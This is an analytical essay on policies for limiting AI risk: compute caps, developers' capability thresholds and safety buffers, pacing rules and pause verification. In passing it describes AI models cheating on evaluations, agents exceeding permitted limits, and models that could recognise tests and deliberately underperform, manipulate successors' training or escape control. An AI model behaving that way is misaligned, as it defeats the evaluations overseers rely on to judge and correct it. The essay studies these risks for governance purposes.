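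As in the resource models, more uncertainty about where the cliff is can be a reason to keep driving. A driver with a D of 150 should continue for 50 miles if the cliff could be anywhere in the next 200 miles, but should brake immediately if it must be within the next 100.

In this example, the driver also knows there is a cliff. Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence built with present methods would probably be fatal, but they argue that "even a 10% chance of human extinction" should be enough to make leaders act. Suppose instead that there is only a 10% chance that the road has a cliff, still equally likely to be anywhere in the next 100 miles. The next mile then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, so braking at once is worthwhile only if D is at least 1,000, or ten times the value of the road. If D is below 900, the driver should go the whole way.

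A 10% risk of extinction might well justify halting at once, but only with a further assumption, such as a refusal to gamble with ruin at any odds. By expected value alone, a 10% risk of losing everything is worth taking if success would make life permanently more than about 11% better, and some people expect far more than that from superintelligence.

The proposers could make a better argument, because the halt is meant to be temporary. If people solve the safety problems first, they can still have the benefits later. Suppose that going ahead now carries a 10% risk of immediate extinction, and that waiting thirty years would cut the risk to 5%. A person who expects to live forty more years, and counts only those years, does better by waiting unless AI would improve life by more than about 13%. A planner who counts the next thousand years does better by waiting however large the improvement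 is, because thirty years are a small part of the total and the 5-point gain in the chance of survival applies to nearly all the rest. That would no longer hold if waiting reduced the risk by only a point or two.

Scher and colleagues defend parts of this case. They support the probability of catastrophe with surveys and statements from AI company leaders, and point out that the nuclear industry guards against risks hundreds of times less likely, with far fewer lives at stake. The comparison shows how casually companies treat AI, although other power stations can replace a reactor's electricity and nothing obvious can replace what superintelligence might discover. They also list the agreement's downsides, including the loss of beneficial AI, the loss of the American lead in the technology and losses to industry, and conclude that racing ahead would be worse. But they do not estimate AI's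 benefits or say how much a halt would reduce the risk, and they explicitly leave a full defence of their pessimism about AI safety to others. Their judgement that the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the value of everything further AI development could bring is reasonable for someone who cares about future generations, but they assert it more than they argue for it.

### Objections and replies

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), think that governments should instead respond to uncertainty with measures that help, or at least do little harm, whichever view of AI turns out to be right. They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, and doubt that anyone can estimate the chance of extinction well enough to base policy on it. Their main proposal is resilience, or making society better at withstanding and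 recovering from harm. They argue that drastic restrictions would leave AI in fewer hands, making society more fragile if superintelligence never arrives.

Scher and colleagues answer a similar objection by arguing that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, are much cheaper than the defences against them. Even where defence eventually wins, as it may in computer security, attackers could have the advantage for a time. The team considers it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against, but offers little evidence for such a strong claim.

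The disagreement is mainly about whether society could recover from a first serious AI accident. Resilience is the better policy if harms come one at a time and people can repair the damage, because they can learn from each accident where to add defences. It is little use against a first accident that permanently ends human control. Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case that probability estimates are unreliable, but this applies to low estimates as much as to high ones, and a government that rejects both still has to decide what to allow.

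The proposers argue against waiting for better evidence, saying that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear and that chips will be harder to track as they spread. Barnett suggests a less burdensome approach that people on both sides might accept. Governments could track AI chips, develop ways to monitor them and require companies to report what their models can do, without halting anything yet. They could then stop later if the evidence became more worrying. His approach also involves an unknown threshold, since nobody knows how far chips can spread before restraint becomes impossible, but acting early on it would sacrifice much less than a complete halt.

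Critics of FLOP limits object that computation is a poor measure of danger, because developers can improve a finished model and a small model trained on excellent data can outperform a larger one trained on bad data. MIRI accepts this and adds that experts have not settled exactly how to count the operations. It still prefers FLOP to a test that comes too late, and it expects computation to track capability more closely under the agreement, because the research restrictions would hold algorithms roughly constant.

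This is a fair defence of FLOP as the best measure available in advance, but it means the cap is only as reliable as the research ban. The limit on further training seems especially uncertain. It allows 10^23 FLOP of further training on models whose original training may have used thousands of times as much, and MIRI says the effect of further training on ability is much less well understood than that of the original run. Scher and colleagues regard the possible invention of more effective methods of further training as a major risk to the agreement.

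The last objection is that the agreement would give up too much. MIRI concedes that a cap set too low would forfeit "a huge amount of value". The proposers reply that people would still have today's models and that specialised systems for medicine or driving could keep improving. These exceptions reduce the loss considerably, because businesses have not yet made full use of existing models. They would not help a patient whose cure depended on research by a more capable general-purpose AI, which the agreement is meant to prevent.

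### Other proposed caps

A 2023 draft treaty that Andrea Miotti helped write had already prohibited AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, the same level as the agreement's cap, and regulated those above 10^21. The cap looks stricter now because the largest models have grown a great deal since then, but it allows more capable systems than it did in 2023. If the computation needed for a given ability fell threefold in each of the two years between the proposals, a run of 10^24 FLOP in 2025 could match the abilities of a 2023 run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

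*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the limits in more recent proposals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, describes a "Compute Pause Button" with a cap of 10^25 FLOP. Miotti and his co-authors chose 10^27 FLOP in *A Narrow Path* (2025), as did Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute in *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

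| Proposal | Ban on training above | Compared with the largest run of September 2025 | Licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 500 times lower | 10^22 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 50 times lower | None stated |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 2 times higher | 10^25 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 2 times higher | 10^25 FLOP |

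The strictest and loosest caps differ by a factor of 1,000, although all four proposals aim to prevent much the same catastrophe. A cap of 10^25 would be 50 times below the largest run so far, and if algorithms became three times more efficient each year, they would close that gap in about three and a half years. The two caps of 10^27 leave no margin, because they would allow runs twice as large as the largest so far. Their safety would depend on whether regulators, who would license every run above 10^25, could recognise a dangerous run before approving it.

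Miotti and Aguirre also propose limiting a group of chips to 10^19 and 10^20 operations per second, respectively. At Aguirre's limit, a developer could reach 10^27 FLOP in about four months. At Miotti's, it would take more than three years, so his speed limit restricts developers much more than his cap does.

Existing laws also set compute thresholds, but they impose extra duties on developers who cross them rather than stopping the training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10^26. A cap at 10^24 would therefore prohibit some training runs that fall below both thresholds.

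## AI developers' capability thresholds and safety buffers

Most leading AI developers have chosen to make models more capable in steps, test for dangerous abilities after each step, and stop when a test suggests that one is close. Their margin, or safety buffer, is the distance between the test result that makes them stop and the ability that worries them. Regulators, by contrast, would have to set a cap on training computation before anyone knew which models were dangerous.

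Stopping at a capability threshold usually means pausing until stronger safeguards are ready. These thresholds also differ from the catastrophic threshold in the argument for halting AI. Anthropic's first policy covered disasters that kill thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, while Yudkowsky and Soares fear extinction. A capability threshold adds to the safety margin if it lies well below the catastrophic one, but not if it measures an unrelated ability.

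### The sixfold buffer of 2023

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first major AI company to publish a policy of this type, the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sorted models into safety levels loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Anthropic put its own models at level 2, meaning they showed only early signs of dangerous abilities. A level 3 model would either substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example with biological weapons, or succeed at half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help.

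Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, or computation adjusted for better training methods. The procedure was this:

1. Test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. Test every three months as well, because better fine-tuning and tools can improve a finished model.
2. Design the tests to give a positive result when a model is still a factor of six in effective compute below the threshold.
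3. After a positive result, continue training only if the next level's safeguards are in place. Otherwise, pause and investigate.
4. If the test was too cautious, write a better one. If the danger is close, wait for the safeguards. If the model has already crossed the threshold, lock access to it and consider deleting it.

Suppose the threshold is at 600 units of effective compute, so the test should turn positive at 100. A model at 99 gets a negative result, and the next test may not come until 396. That leaves a factor of 1.5 before the threshold, so training can continue while the testers finish their work.

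Anthropic admitted that nobody could establish a true upper limit on a model's abilities. It said higher safety levels might require a wider buffer and a test at every doubling.

### From a number to a judgement

The sixfold buffer lasted thirteen months. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) explains that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict a buffer's size with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions. Some tests had also left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Leaving these out can make a model look safer than it is.

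Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced the numerical buffer with a requirement to show that a model was sufficiently far below each threshold, or else to treat the model as having crossed it. The company kept the fourfold interval between tests but lengthened the three-month interval to six months, because the shorter one had pushed teams to test frequently at the expense of quality. If a model was only just below a threshold, Anthropic could also test it again before a fourfold increase.

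This rule is better in principle because the safety margin widens when the tests are poor. A company that cannot tell how close a model is to a threshold has to add safeguards early, and Anthropic says it did so in unclear cases. The rule's weakness is that the company judges whether its own evidence is good enough.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, was a complete rewrite. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) says that pre-set capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Stronger models also become available before such studies finish.

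The other main reason was competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace. It also doubts that any company could provide the strongest safeguards on its own, and cites a RAND report that calls the strictest standard for protecting models from theft "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the April revision, contains no testing interval in effective compute and no numerical buffer. Anthropic instead publishes a report every three to six months on whether its models' benefits justify their risks. It commits itself to delaying development in two situations:

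- It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, and Anthropic's own precautions are weaker than theirs.

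Anthropic says that in other situations it would strongly consider a pause. Its safety margin therefore depends partly on what competitors do, even though a competitor catching up doesn't move the threshold. Anthropic's reasoning is sound if its competitors would go ahead anyway, since stopping alone would then protect few people, but every developer can make the same argument about its own competitors.

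A "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research. The July revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) counts this threshold as crossed if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

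Anthropic illustrates a doubling as growth in effective compute from ninefold to 81-fold a year. At that speed, effective compute would grow ninefold in six months, more than the old buffer, so a report every six months would be far too slow. Anthropic also promises to publish an assessment within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use may pose significant new risks. Effective compute would grow only about 1.4-fold in that time, but the 30 days start only once the company has recognised the danger.

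### Early warnings at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. Google DeepMind promised an adequate safety buffer but did not give its size. If effective compute grew sixfold between tests, a sixfold buffer would leave no room for error.

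Google's threshold is a model that can help a non-expert "significantly" with known biological threats, and OpenAI's is one that gives "meaningfully improved assistance" to people with basic training. Karnofsky (2024) quotes both in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* and points out that they leave a lot of room for interpretation. This did little harm while models failed even easy tests, because a model that cannot answer questions about weapons is far from the threshold however the wording is interpreted.

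Karnofsky suggests pairing each threshold with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that developers could in principle run and use for key decisions. For example, a limit eval might test whether an AI model can guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. Developers could then use cheaper tests, as long as a model that fails the cheaper test would almost certainly fail the limit eval too. If a model passes the limit eval, developers have no practical way left to show that it is safe, and Karnofsky thinks they should assume a strong possibility that it has the dangerous ability.

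### Three conditions for a buffer

A buffer prevents a crossing only under three conditions:

- **The test tracks the danger.** A model that comes closer to the dangerous ability must do better on the test.
- **The test's error is smaller than the buffer.** Otherwise the result may turn positive only after the model has crossed the threshold.
- **No step jumps the buffer.** Otherwise a model can go from a negative result to the far side of the threshold before the next test.

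Errors and steps use up the same buffer, so the buffer must be larger than the two multiplied together. The fisheries formula shows how little error a sixfold buffer can absorb. The table covers the worst case, in which a model narrowly tests negative and then grows by a full step. The last column gives the largest typical error (one standard deviation) that still leaves a 95% chance of catching the model in time.

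| Growth between tests | Room left for error | Largest typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 4 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 times | None | None |

Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would have needed tests that could locate a threshold to within about 30% in effective compute. If the tests were typically off by a factor of three, testing at every fourfold increase in effective compute would have required a buffer of about 24-fold. If they were typically off by a factor of ten, it would have required a buffer of nearly 180-fold.

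Improvements to finished models also use up the buffer. If better tools and fine-tuning triple effective compute each year, they multiply it by 1.3 over three months. Combined with a fourfold step, that makes a 5.3-fold increase, which stays within the buffer. Over six months they multiply it by 1.7, and the combined increase of 6.9 times exceeds the buffer.

### The conditions in 2026

Anthropic's experience with biology suggests that as models improve, easy tests stop showing which ones are dangerous. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that any model with the ability passes a certain test. If only 5% of models without the ability also pass, a pass raises the probability that the model has it to 69%. If 80% of models without the ability pass, a pass raises the probability only to 12%. A failure would still be reassuring, but capable models no longer fail.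 Anthropic reported a similar problem with AI research in February 2026. It concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the relevant threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective.

The clearest evidence of measurement error comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, a 24-fold spread, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. If time horizons double every four months, roughly the recent pace, that spread equals a year and a half of progress. *From AGI to ASI* puts growth in effective computation at tenfold a year. At that rate, effective computation grows about 30-fold in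 a year and a half, which is five times the old buffer.

This comparison is rough, and METR was not testing for any of the companies' thresholds. But more testing would not shrink the spread as it would random error, because testers have to decide whether a model that gets an answer by cheating has shown the ability they were trying to measure.

The steps between tests have also been large compared with the distance between thresholds. OpenAI uses High for models that could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and Critical for models that could create a new kind of threat. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber capability, the first model to be treated that way. It named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model on 1 September, as it recounts in *Path to Astra*. At tenfold growth a year, the seven months between these announcements correspond to 3.8-fold growth,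 slightly less than one of Anthropic's fourfold steps. A company that tested only at those intervals could find a model just short of High and then, at the next test, one that was already Critical. The announcement dates are only a rough guide to when the models gained the abilities, especially as OpenAI applied the High label as a precaution.

Some of the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 followed incidents in which AI agents exceeded their permitted limits, rather than test results within a pre-set margin. A capability buffer might not have prevented these incidents, because even a modestly capable agent can do harm if its developers have not contained it properly. The pauses are evidence that developers respond to visible failures, but only weak evidence that their buffers would make them pause in time.

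### The value of a warning

Despite these problems, testing has a major advantage over a fixed cap such as the proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP, because it can show where the threshold is. On the earlier scale from 0 to 100, with an even prior, a planner without tests should stop at 100 − D, where D is the loss from crossing. Now suppose a test before each step warns the planner if that step would cross the threshold, but misses the danger with probability q. The planner stops at any warning. Only the missed crossings do harm, so the expected cost of each step is q times what it was before, and the rule for stopping without a warning becomes:

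stop at 100 − q × D

If the loss D is 90, the planner without tests stops at 10. With tests that miss one danger in ten, the planner can go on to 91 unless a warning comes first. This is a strong argument for even mediocre tests when the loss is moderate. If the loss is 1,000, the same tests would not justify even the first step, and tests that miss one danger in twenty would justify going only to 50. People who believe the loss would be enormous can therefore agree that tests are useful and still demand an early stop.

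Smaller real-world failures can also serve as warnings. Karnofsky leaves fraud off his list of thresholds partly because early cases would lead banks to improve their defences before the damage became very large. If loss of control developed in the same way, developers could learn from minor escapes before any model could escape permanently. This is the best reason to expect training in steps to work even when formal tests are poor.

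In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to get used to such failures as escape attempts gradually become more determined and competent, so that they are old news by the time one succeeds. They also point out that the Covid pandemic did not lead governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though scientists could not rule out a laboratory leak as its cause. The comparison is a fair reason not to rely on public alarm. It is less convincing about developers, who have paused work after incidents, though a temporary pause is much easier than giving up a technology.

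### Abilities that defeat the test

The most serious objection is that the abilities that make a model dangerous may also let it defeat the test. A model that could escape human control would probably need to understand its situation, plan and deceive people, and it could use the same abilities to recognise a test and deliberately do badly. In the formula, q would then be close to 1 for the dangerous models, and the stopping point would return to 100 − D. Years of accurate results on weaker models would not show that the test works on dangerous ones, because the weaker models could not have hidden anything.

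Anthropic raised this possibility in 2023, when it wrote that a level 4 model might conceal its abilities under some testing methods. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic also warns that AI systems used inside a company might manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence about their own safety. It adds that AI may eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments, and that developers should then carefully analyse the possibility that much of the key evidence is suspect.

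Testers can partly answer this objection by training a model specifically to do well on a test, undoing the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, or examining its internal workings. A model might also learn to cheat clumsily before it learns to cheat well, and the cheating METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol was visible enough to score. But testers can count only the cheating they catch. The objection is therefore weakest for abilities such as giving advice about weapons, which a model can have without any skill at deception, and strongest for loss of control, the danger behind the argument for stopping early.

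### Limits on risk

A developer could avoid capability thresholds by limiting the risk directly. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe how other industries do this. American aviation regulators allow at most a 1 in a billion chance per flight hour of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year.

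Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds are in theory the ideal basis for decisions, because they specify how much harm is acceptable and how likely it may be. Such thresholds also make it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable only after building a model it wants to release. But estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable, and a strict limit would reward companies for producing low estimates. As in ruin avoidance, a strict limit on total risk also allows very different margins under different priors.

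For now, Koessler and colleagues recommend using training computation to identify the models that need closer attention. Companies would use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to decide whether to proceed.

Basing a capability threshold on a risk estimate doesn't remove the error in the estimate. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of 100, the threshold will be in the wrong place too. But people can debate the estimate before a finished model is waiting for release. The recommendation also assumed that developers could measure capability more reliably than risk, and by 2026 that advantage had narrowed. Anthropic has since moved towards overall judgements about risk because its capability tests became ambiguous, not because its risk estimates had become reliable. Koessler and colleagues think regulators ultimately have the most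 legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable. That seems right, since most of the people who would bear the risk have no say in a company's policy.

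## Limiting the pace of AI development

Limiting the pace of AI development is attractive when nobody knows where the threshold is because, unlike a cap on capability, it doesn't require anyone to decide how far developers may go. In 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued that slowing down could allow an extra year or two for making models pursue the goals their developers intend, understanding how they work and testing them.

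The value of slowing AI development depends on what people learn or build in the extra time. The extra time alone does not make a threshold safer to approach. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere on the scale from 0 to 100, and crossing it causes catastrophe immediately, a planner who reaches 60 has run a 60% risk whether getting there took five years or twenty.

### Danger by time and danger by advance

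In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. State risk grows the longer AI stays at a given level of capability, because each use of a model is another chance for harm. Step risk comes from each advance, because nobody yet knows how a stronger model will behave. If crossing a fixed threshold causes a catastrophe immediately, there is only step risk.

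Suppose a developer makes ten advances and spends two months at each new level. Each advance carries a 1% chance of catastrophe (step risk), and each month at any level carries a 0.2% chance (state risk). The total risk is 13.1%. If the developer spends four months at each level instead, the total rises to 16.5%, because the number of advances is the same but the exposure to state risk lasts twice as long. Adding a ten-month pause in which nobody learns anything to the original schedule raises the total to 14.8%, because state risk continues during the pause and step risk returns when the advances resume.

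Now suppose that research during the pause removes 3% of all later danger each month. A ten-month pause at the start lowers the total risk to 11.4%, but the same pause just before the last advance raises it to 14.3%, because little danger is left for the new knowledge to reduce. An extra month is worth taking when

m × A > w

where m is the share of later danger that a month of research removes, A is the danger still ahead and w is the danger of standing still for a month. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan, derives this condition for a developer that resumes its old path after the pause.

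Pausing later can be better because stronger models may make safety research more productive, and because lessons learned on weak models may not apply to strong ones. In one of the paper's examples, research becomes three times as productive as development proceeds, and half of what people learn at the start is useless by the end. The best time for a one-year pause then moves from the start to month 9.2, leaving a 27% risk of catastrophe instead of 30%. But this calculation treats the danger at each capability level as known. If the threshold's location is unknown, a planner who delays the pause to get better research may cross it first.

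The value of Amodei's year or two therefore depends on m, which nobody has measured. The paper's main scenario assumes that safety research at its usual share of computation removes 8.3% of later danger each month. The table shows how much of the later danger would remain after extra research at that rate and at lower rates.

| Productivity of safety research | Danger left after one extra year | Danger left after two extra years |
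|---|---|---|
| As the scenario assumes | 36% | 13% |
| Half as high | 60% | 36% |
| A tenth as high | 90% | 81% |
| Zero | 100% | 100% |

According to Amodei, safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than with earlier ones. That is plausible, since researchers can now study capable systems directly, but it doesn't show which row of the table is right.

### Quotas and speed limits

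A regulator may also know less about the danger than the company developing the technology. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies a regulator who does not know what the company will learn, how quickly, or whether it can learn anything. The company learns only by developing the technology further, which is irreversible. The company also prefers to go further than society would want, perhaps because it would not pay for all the harm.

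Suppose a step is worth 1 to society if it is harmless and costs 4 if it is harmful. Society should take the step only if the chance of harm is below 20%. The regulator thinks that the chance is 30% and that the company would bear a quarter of the harm. A tax of 0.6 would then make the company go ahead exactly when society gains.

But suppose the company would really bear only a tenth of the harm, and its private tests lower the chance of harm to 25%. It expects to gain 0.75 − 0.1 − 0.6 = 0.05, so it takes the step, even though society expects to lose 0.25. Koh and Sanguanmoo use the term "weak optimism" for a company that is confident enough to continue but not enough for society to want it to. They show that weak optimism can cause unlimited damage under many ordinary taxes. In the worst case, the company learns nothing for a while and then becomes steadily more confident because no disaster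 has happened. AI developers could follow the same pattern if they treat each safe model as evidence that the next will be safe.

The policy with the best guarantee is a fixed entry fee, no further tax on development, and a hard quota that the company may not exceed. Below the quota, the company is free to stop if it gets bad news. Society would want it to stop too, because the company is more eager than society to continue. The drawback is that a company at the quota must stop even if it has privately and correctly learned that the next step is harmless. If the regulator also learns, the best quota changes, but only with the regulator's own beliefs.

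A quota limits the level of development. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, derive a limit on its speed by adding a second way to learn, which is to wait. Some side effects appear only with time, regardless of how far development has gone. Waiting can therefore be better than taking a step now, even if the step is worth taking. In the example, a step with a 15% chance of harm is worth 0.25. If a year's research has a 75% chance of showing that the step is safe and a 25% chance of raising the estimated chance of harm to 60%, waiting is worth 0.75, minus the loss from a year's delay.

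The regulator sets the speed limit as follows:

1. Work out the path of development that would be best for society if the regulator controlled the technology and had only its own information.
2. Forbid the company to be ahead of that path at any date, but let it go more slowly without penalty.
3. Update the rest of the path as the regulator learns, from the passage of time and from the development so far.

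The proof compares the speed limit with every other system of taxes, subsidies and bans in the model. The company may know no more than the regulator, in which case no policy can do better than the regulator's own best path, so the value of that path is the most any policy can guarantee. The speed limit guarantees that value because a company that goes more slowly than the limit does so to keep the option of stopping, which is worth at least as much to society as to the company. This holds no matter how the company learns or how little of the harm it bears.

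Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology has finitely many levels, the speed limit is the only policy that has this guarantee and that the regulator never has a reason to replace. This matters for AI because a company that expects the rules to change under pressure has a reason to push ahead and create that pressure.

The guarantee covers the worst case for what the company knows and wants, but it still depends on the regulator's prior probability that the technology is harmful and its estimate of the size of the harm. If those are wrong, the limit will be wrong too. The model also assumes a single company that is never more cautious than society and has no foreign rival. It therefore provides a good reason to prefer an adjustable limit to a tax or a permanent cap, but doesn't establish whether the right speed for AI is fast, slow or zero.

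The model can include protection by assuming that a harmful technology becomes harmless over time, but more slowly the further development has gone. The best policy is still an adaptive speed limit. Under this assumption, anyone who hopes to solve the safety problem later has a reason to keep development at a low level until then.

### A ceiling on monthly risk

The AI Futures Project, a research group, offers four ways for the US government to slow its own companies:

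- **A temporary pause** on improving frontier models, during which companies could spend all their computation on serving customers.
- **Minimum shares of computation**, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish.
- **Older models for AI research**, so that companies could use only models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier.
- **A ceiling on risk**, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by independent assessors.

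The group considers the ceiling the best of these in principle, because it slows companies only when that reduces the danger. A company could also stay under the ceiling by withdrawing a misbehaving model or by using a safer but less efficient design.

The 1% comes from a worked example. Assessors estimate that going from AI that automates all coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything would take 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. Regulation could reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the total risk is about 42%. But if slower development stretched the period to 30 months, the same monthly risk would add up to 60%. A monthly ceiling therefore also needs a limit on duration or total risk, as does a ceiling on the risk of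 each step.

The ceiling also needs accurate assessors. If they judged each company's risk to be 1% a month when it was really 5%, three companies would together have a 94% chance of causing a catastrophe within 18 months. The AI Futures Project admits that companies would press assessors to call their models safe, and that a hostile government could use subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked. The ceiling is attractive because it limits the risk of catastrophe directly, but assessors would have to estimate that risk without ever having observed such a catastrophe.

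### A deadline set by a rival

A leading country that slows down may lose its lead. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* tests whether a government can promise both to keep monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay each stage of development by no more than a year. A year is the estimated time a rival would need to catch up with a leader that had halted. In the paper's scenario, the ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, or 4.8% in total.

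The minimum productivity of safety research follows in four steps:

1. Without any new safety knowledge, simply having the final model in existence would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Researchers must therefore halve the danger about 5.8 times.
2. At the assumed productivity, and with all computation devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months.
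3. Full-speed development takes 18 months and the deadline allows 12 more, which makes 30.
4. If safety research were less than 17.2/30, or about 0.57, times as productive as assumed, the work would not fit into 30 months and no policy could keep both promises.

Passing this test is not enough, because development also needs some of the computation. In one policy the paper gives, the developer does only safety research for a year. Total computation quadruples in that time, so the developer can then follow its original development path with an eighth of its computation instead of half, and spend the rest on safety. This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. The paper leaves open whether any policy can keep them if that figure is between 0.57 and 0.69.

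With the ceiling at 0.69, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years and would receive nothing for the first 30 months. If safety research is as productive as assumed, a developer could meet the ceiling by spending only the first 7.5 months on learning. The loss would then be 4.1%, and the risk would still be about 8%.

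These inputs are judgments rather than measurements. The 75%, the 40%, the 18 months and the year of delay come from the AI Futures Project's example, and the paper sets the productivity of safety research at whatever value would make a year's pause reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. The scenario therefore assumes that a pause works well. Its results hold when the starting risk is only 5%, but only because the ceiling falls in the same proportion. If half of what researchers learn early does not carry over to stronger models, the policy that starts with a year of learning requires safety research to be more productive than the scenario assumes. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a reply to the employees' letter, also calls it unclear how much automated research would speed up AI or add to severe risks, and favours preparation for now.

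The reasoning is more useful than the percentages because it shows that a government cannot choose a risk ceiling and a deadline independently. It also shows that the safety margin a government can promise depends on the lowest productivity of safety research it must plan for. The ceiling alone guarantees very little, since danger that stayed at 4.8% a month for all 30 months would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe. The total is much lower under the policy because danger reaches the ceiling only at the end.

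The other proposals set how companies use their computation but leave the danger uncertain. They would keep developers working with dangerous systems for longer, so if safety research turned out to be useless, minimum shares that delayed the final model by a year would raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A rule requiring older models for research would raise it by 16.8 points. A ceiling makes the delay uncertain instead. At half the assumed productivity, the ceiling in the scenario would delay development by 25 months, and at a quarter, by 52 months, far beyond the one-year deadline.

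### Committing before the research pays off

A regulator may have to divide computation between safety and other uses before learning how safety research works. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies minimax regret to this choice. Regret is the extra chance of catastrophe compared with the choice an informed regulator would have made. The regulator considers 13 possibilities, which differ in, among other things, how productive safety research is, whether its lessons carry over to stronger models and whether it also makes AI more capable.

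The rule must not reduce the services customers receive by more than 11.5% compared with full-speed development, or delay any stage by more than a year. In the ten possibilities where safety research does not advance capability, the best fixed rule comes within 0.15 points of the informed choice. The worst regret rises to 5.90 points when safety research advances capability and developers can turn their research computers over to customers as soon as the final model is finished. Safety work then reduces customers' services less than expected, and an informed regulator would have required more of it.

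A policy can have low regret and still leave a high chance of catastrophe. With a known technology at the scenario's usual productivity, the best rule that keeps the shares constant leaves a 58% chance, and one that concentrates safety research early leaves 51%. Regret is low because the informed regulator has the same tight budget and does almost as badly. The policy that lowers the chance to 8% gives up far more services. Minimax regret helps the regulator divide a given budget but not decide how large the budget should be, which largely determines how safe the result is.

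### Checking a joint pause

If the two leading countries paused together, neither would lose ground to the other. Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that each could still gain by developing AI in secret, so each must be able to detect cheating in time. The time available for detection shrinks even if both comply, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and a secret project that starts later can go faster. In Gan's example, a secret project by a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if it began at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began a year later and 5.7 months if it began two years later.

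Both countries pay for monitoring. They need more of it as the response time shrinks, until it costs more than cooperation is worth to them:

| Monitoring cost | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 31.8 |
| Baseline | 18.9 |
| Twice the baseline | Never |

If the other country needed two months to restart development after discovering cheating, the baseline date would fall to month 10.9. If the two countries had equal computation and the second country relied on its own research, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and cooperation would never hold at the baseline cost. The values the countries place on survival and control are invented for the example, so these dates don't predict how long a real treaty would last.

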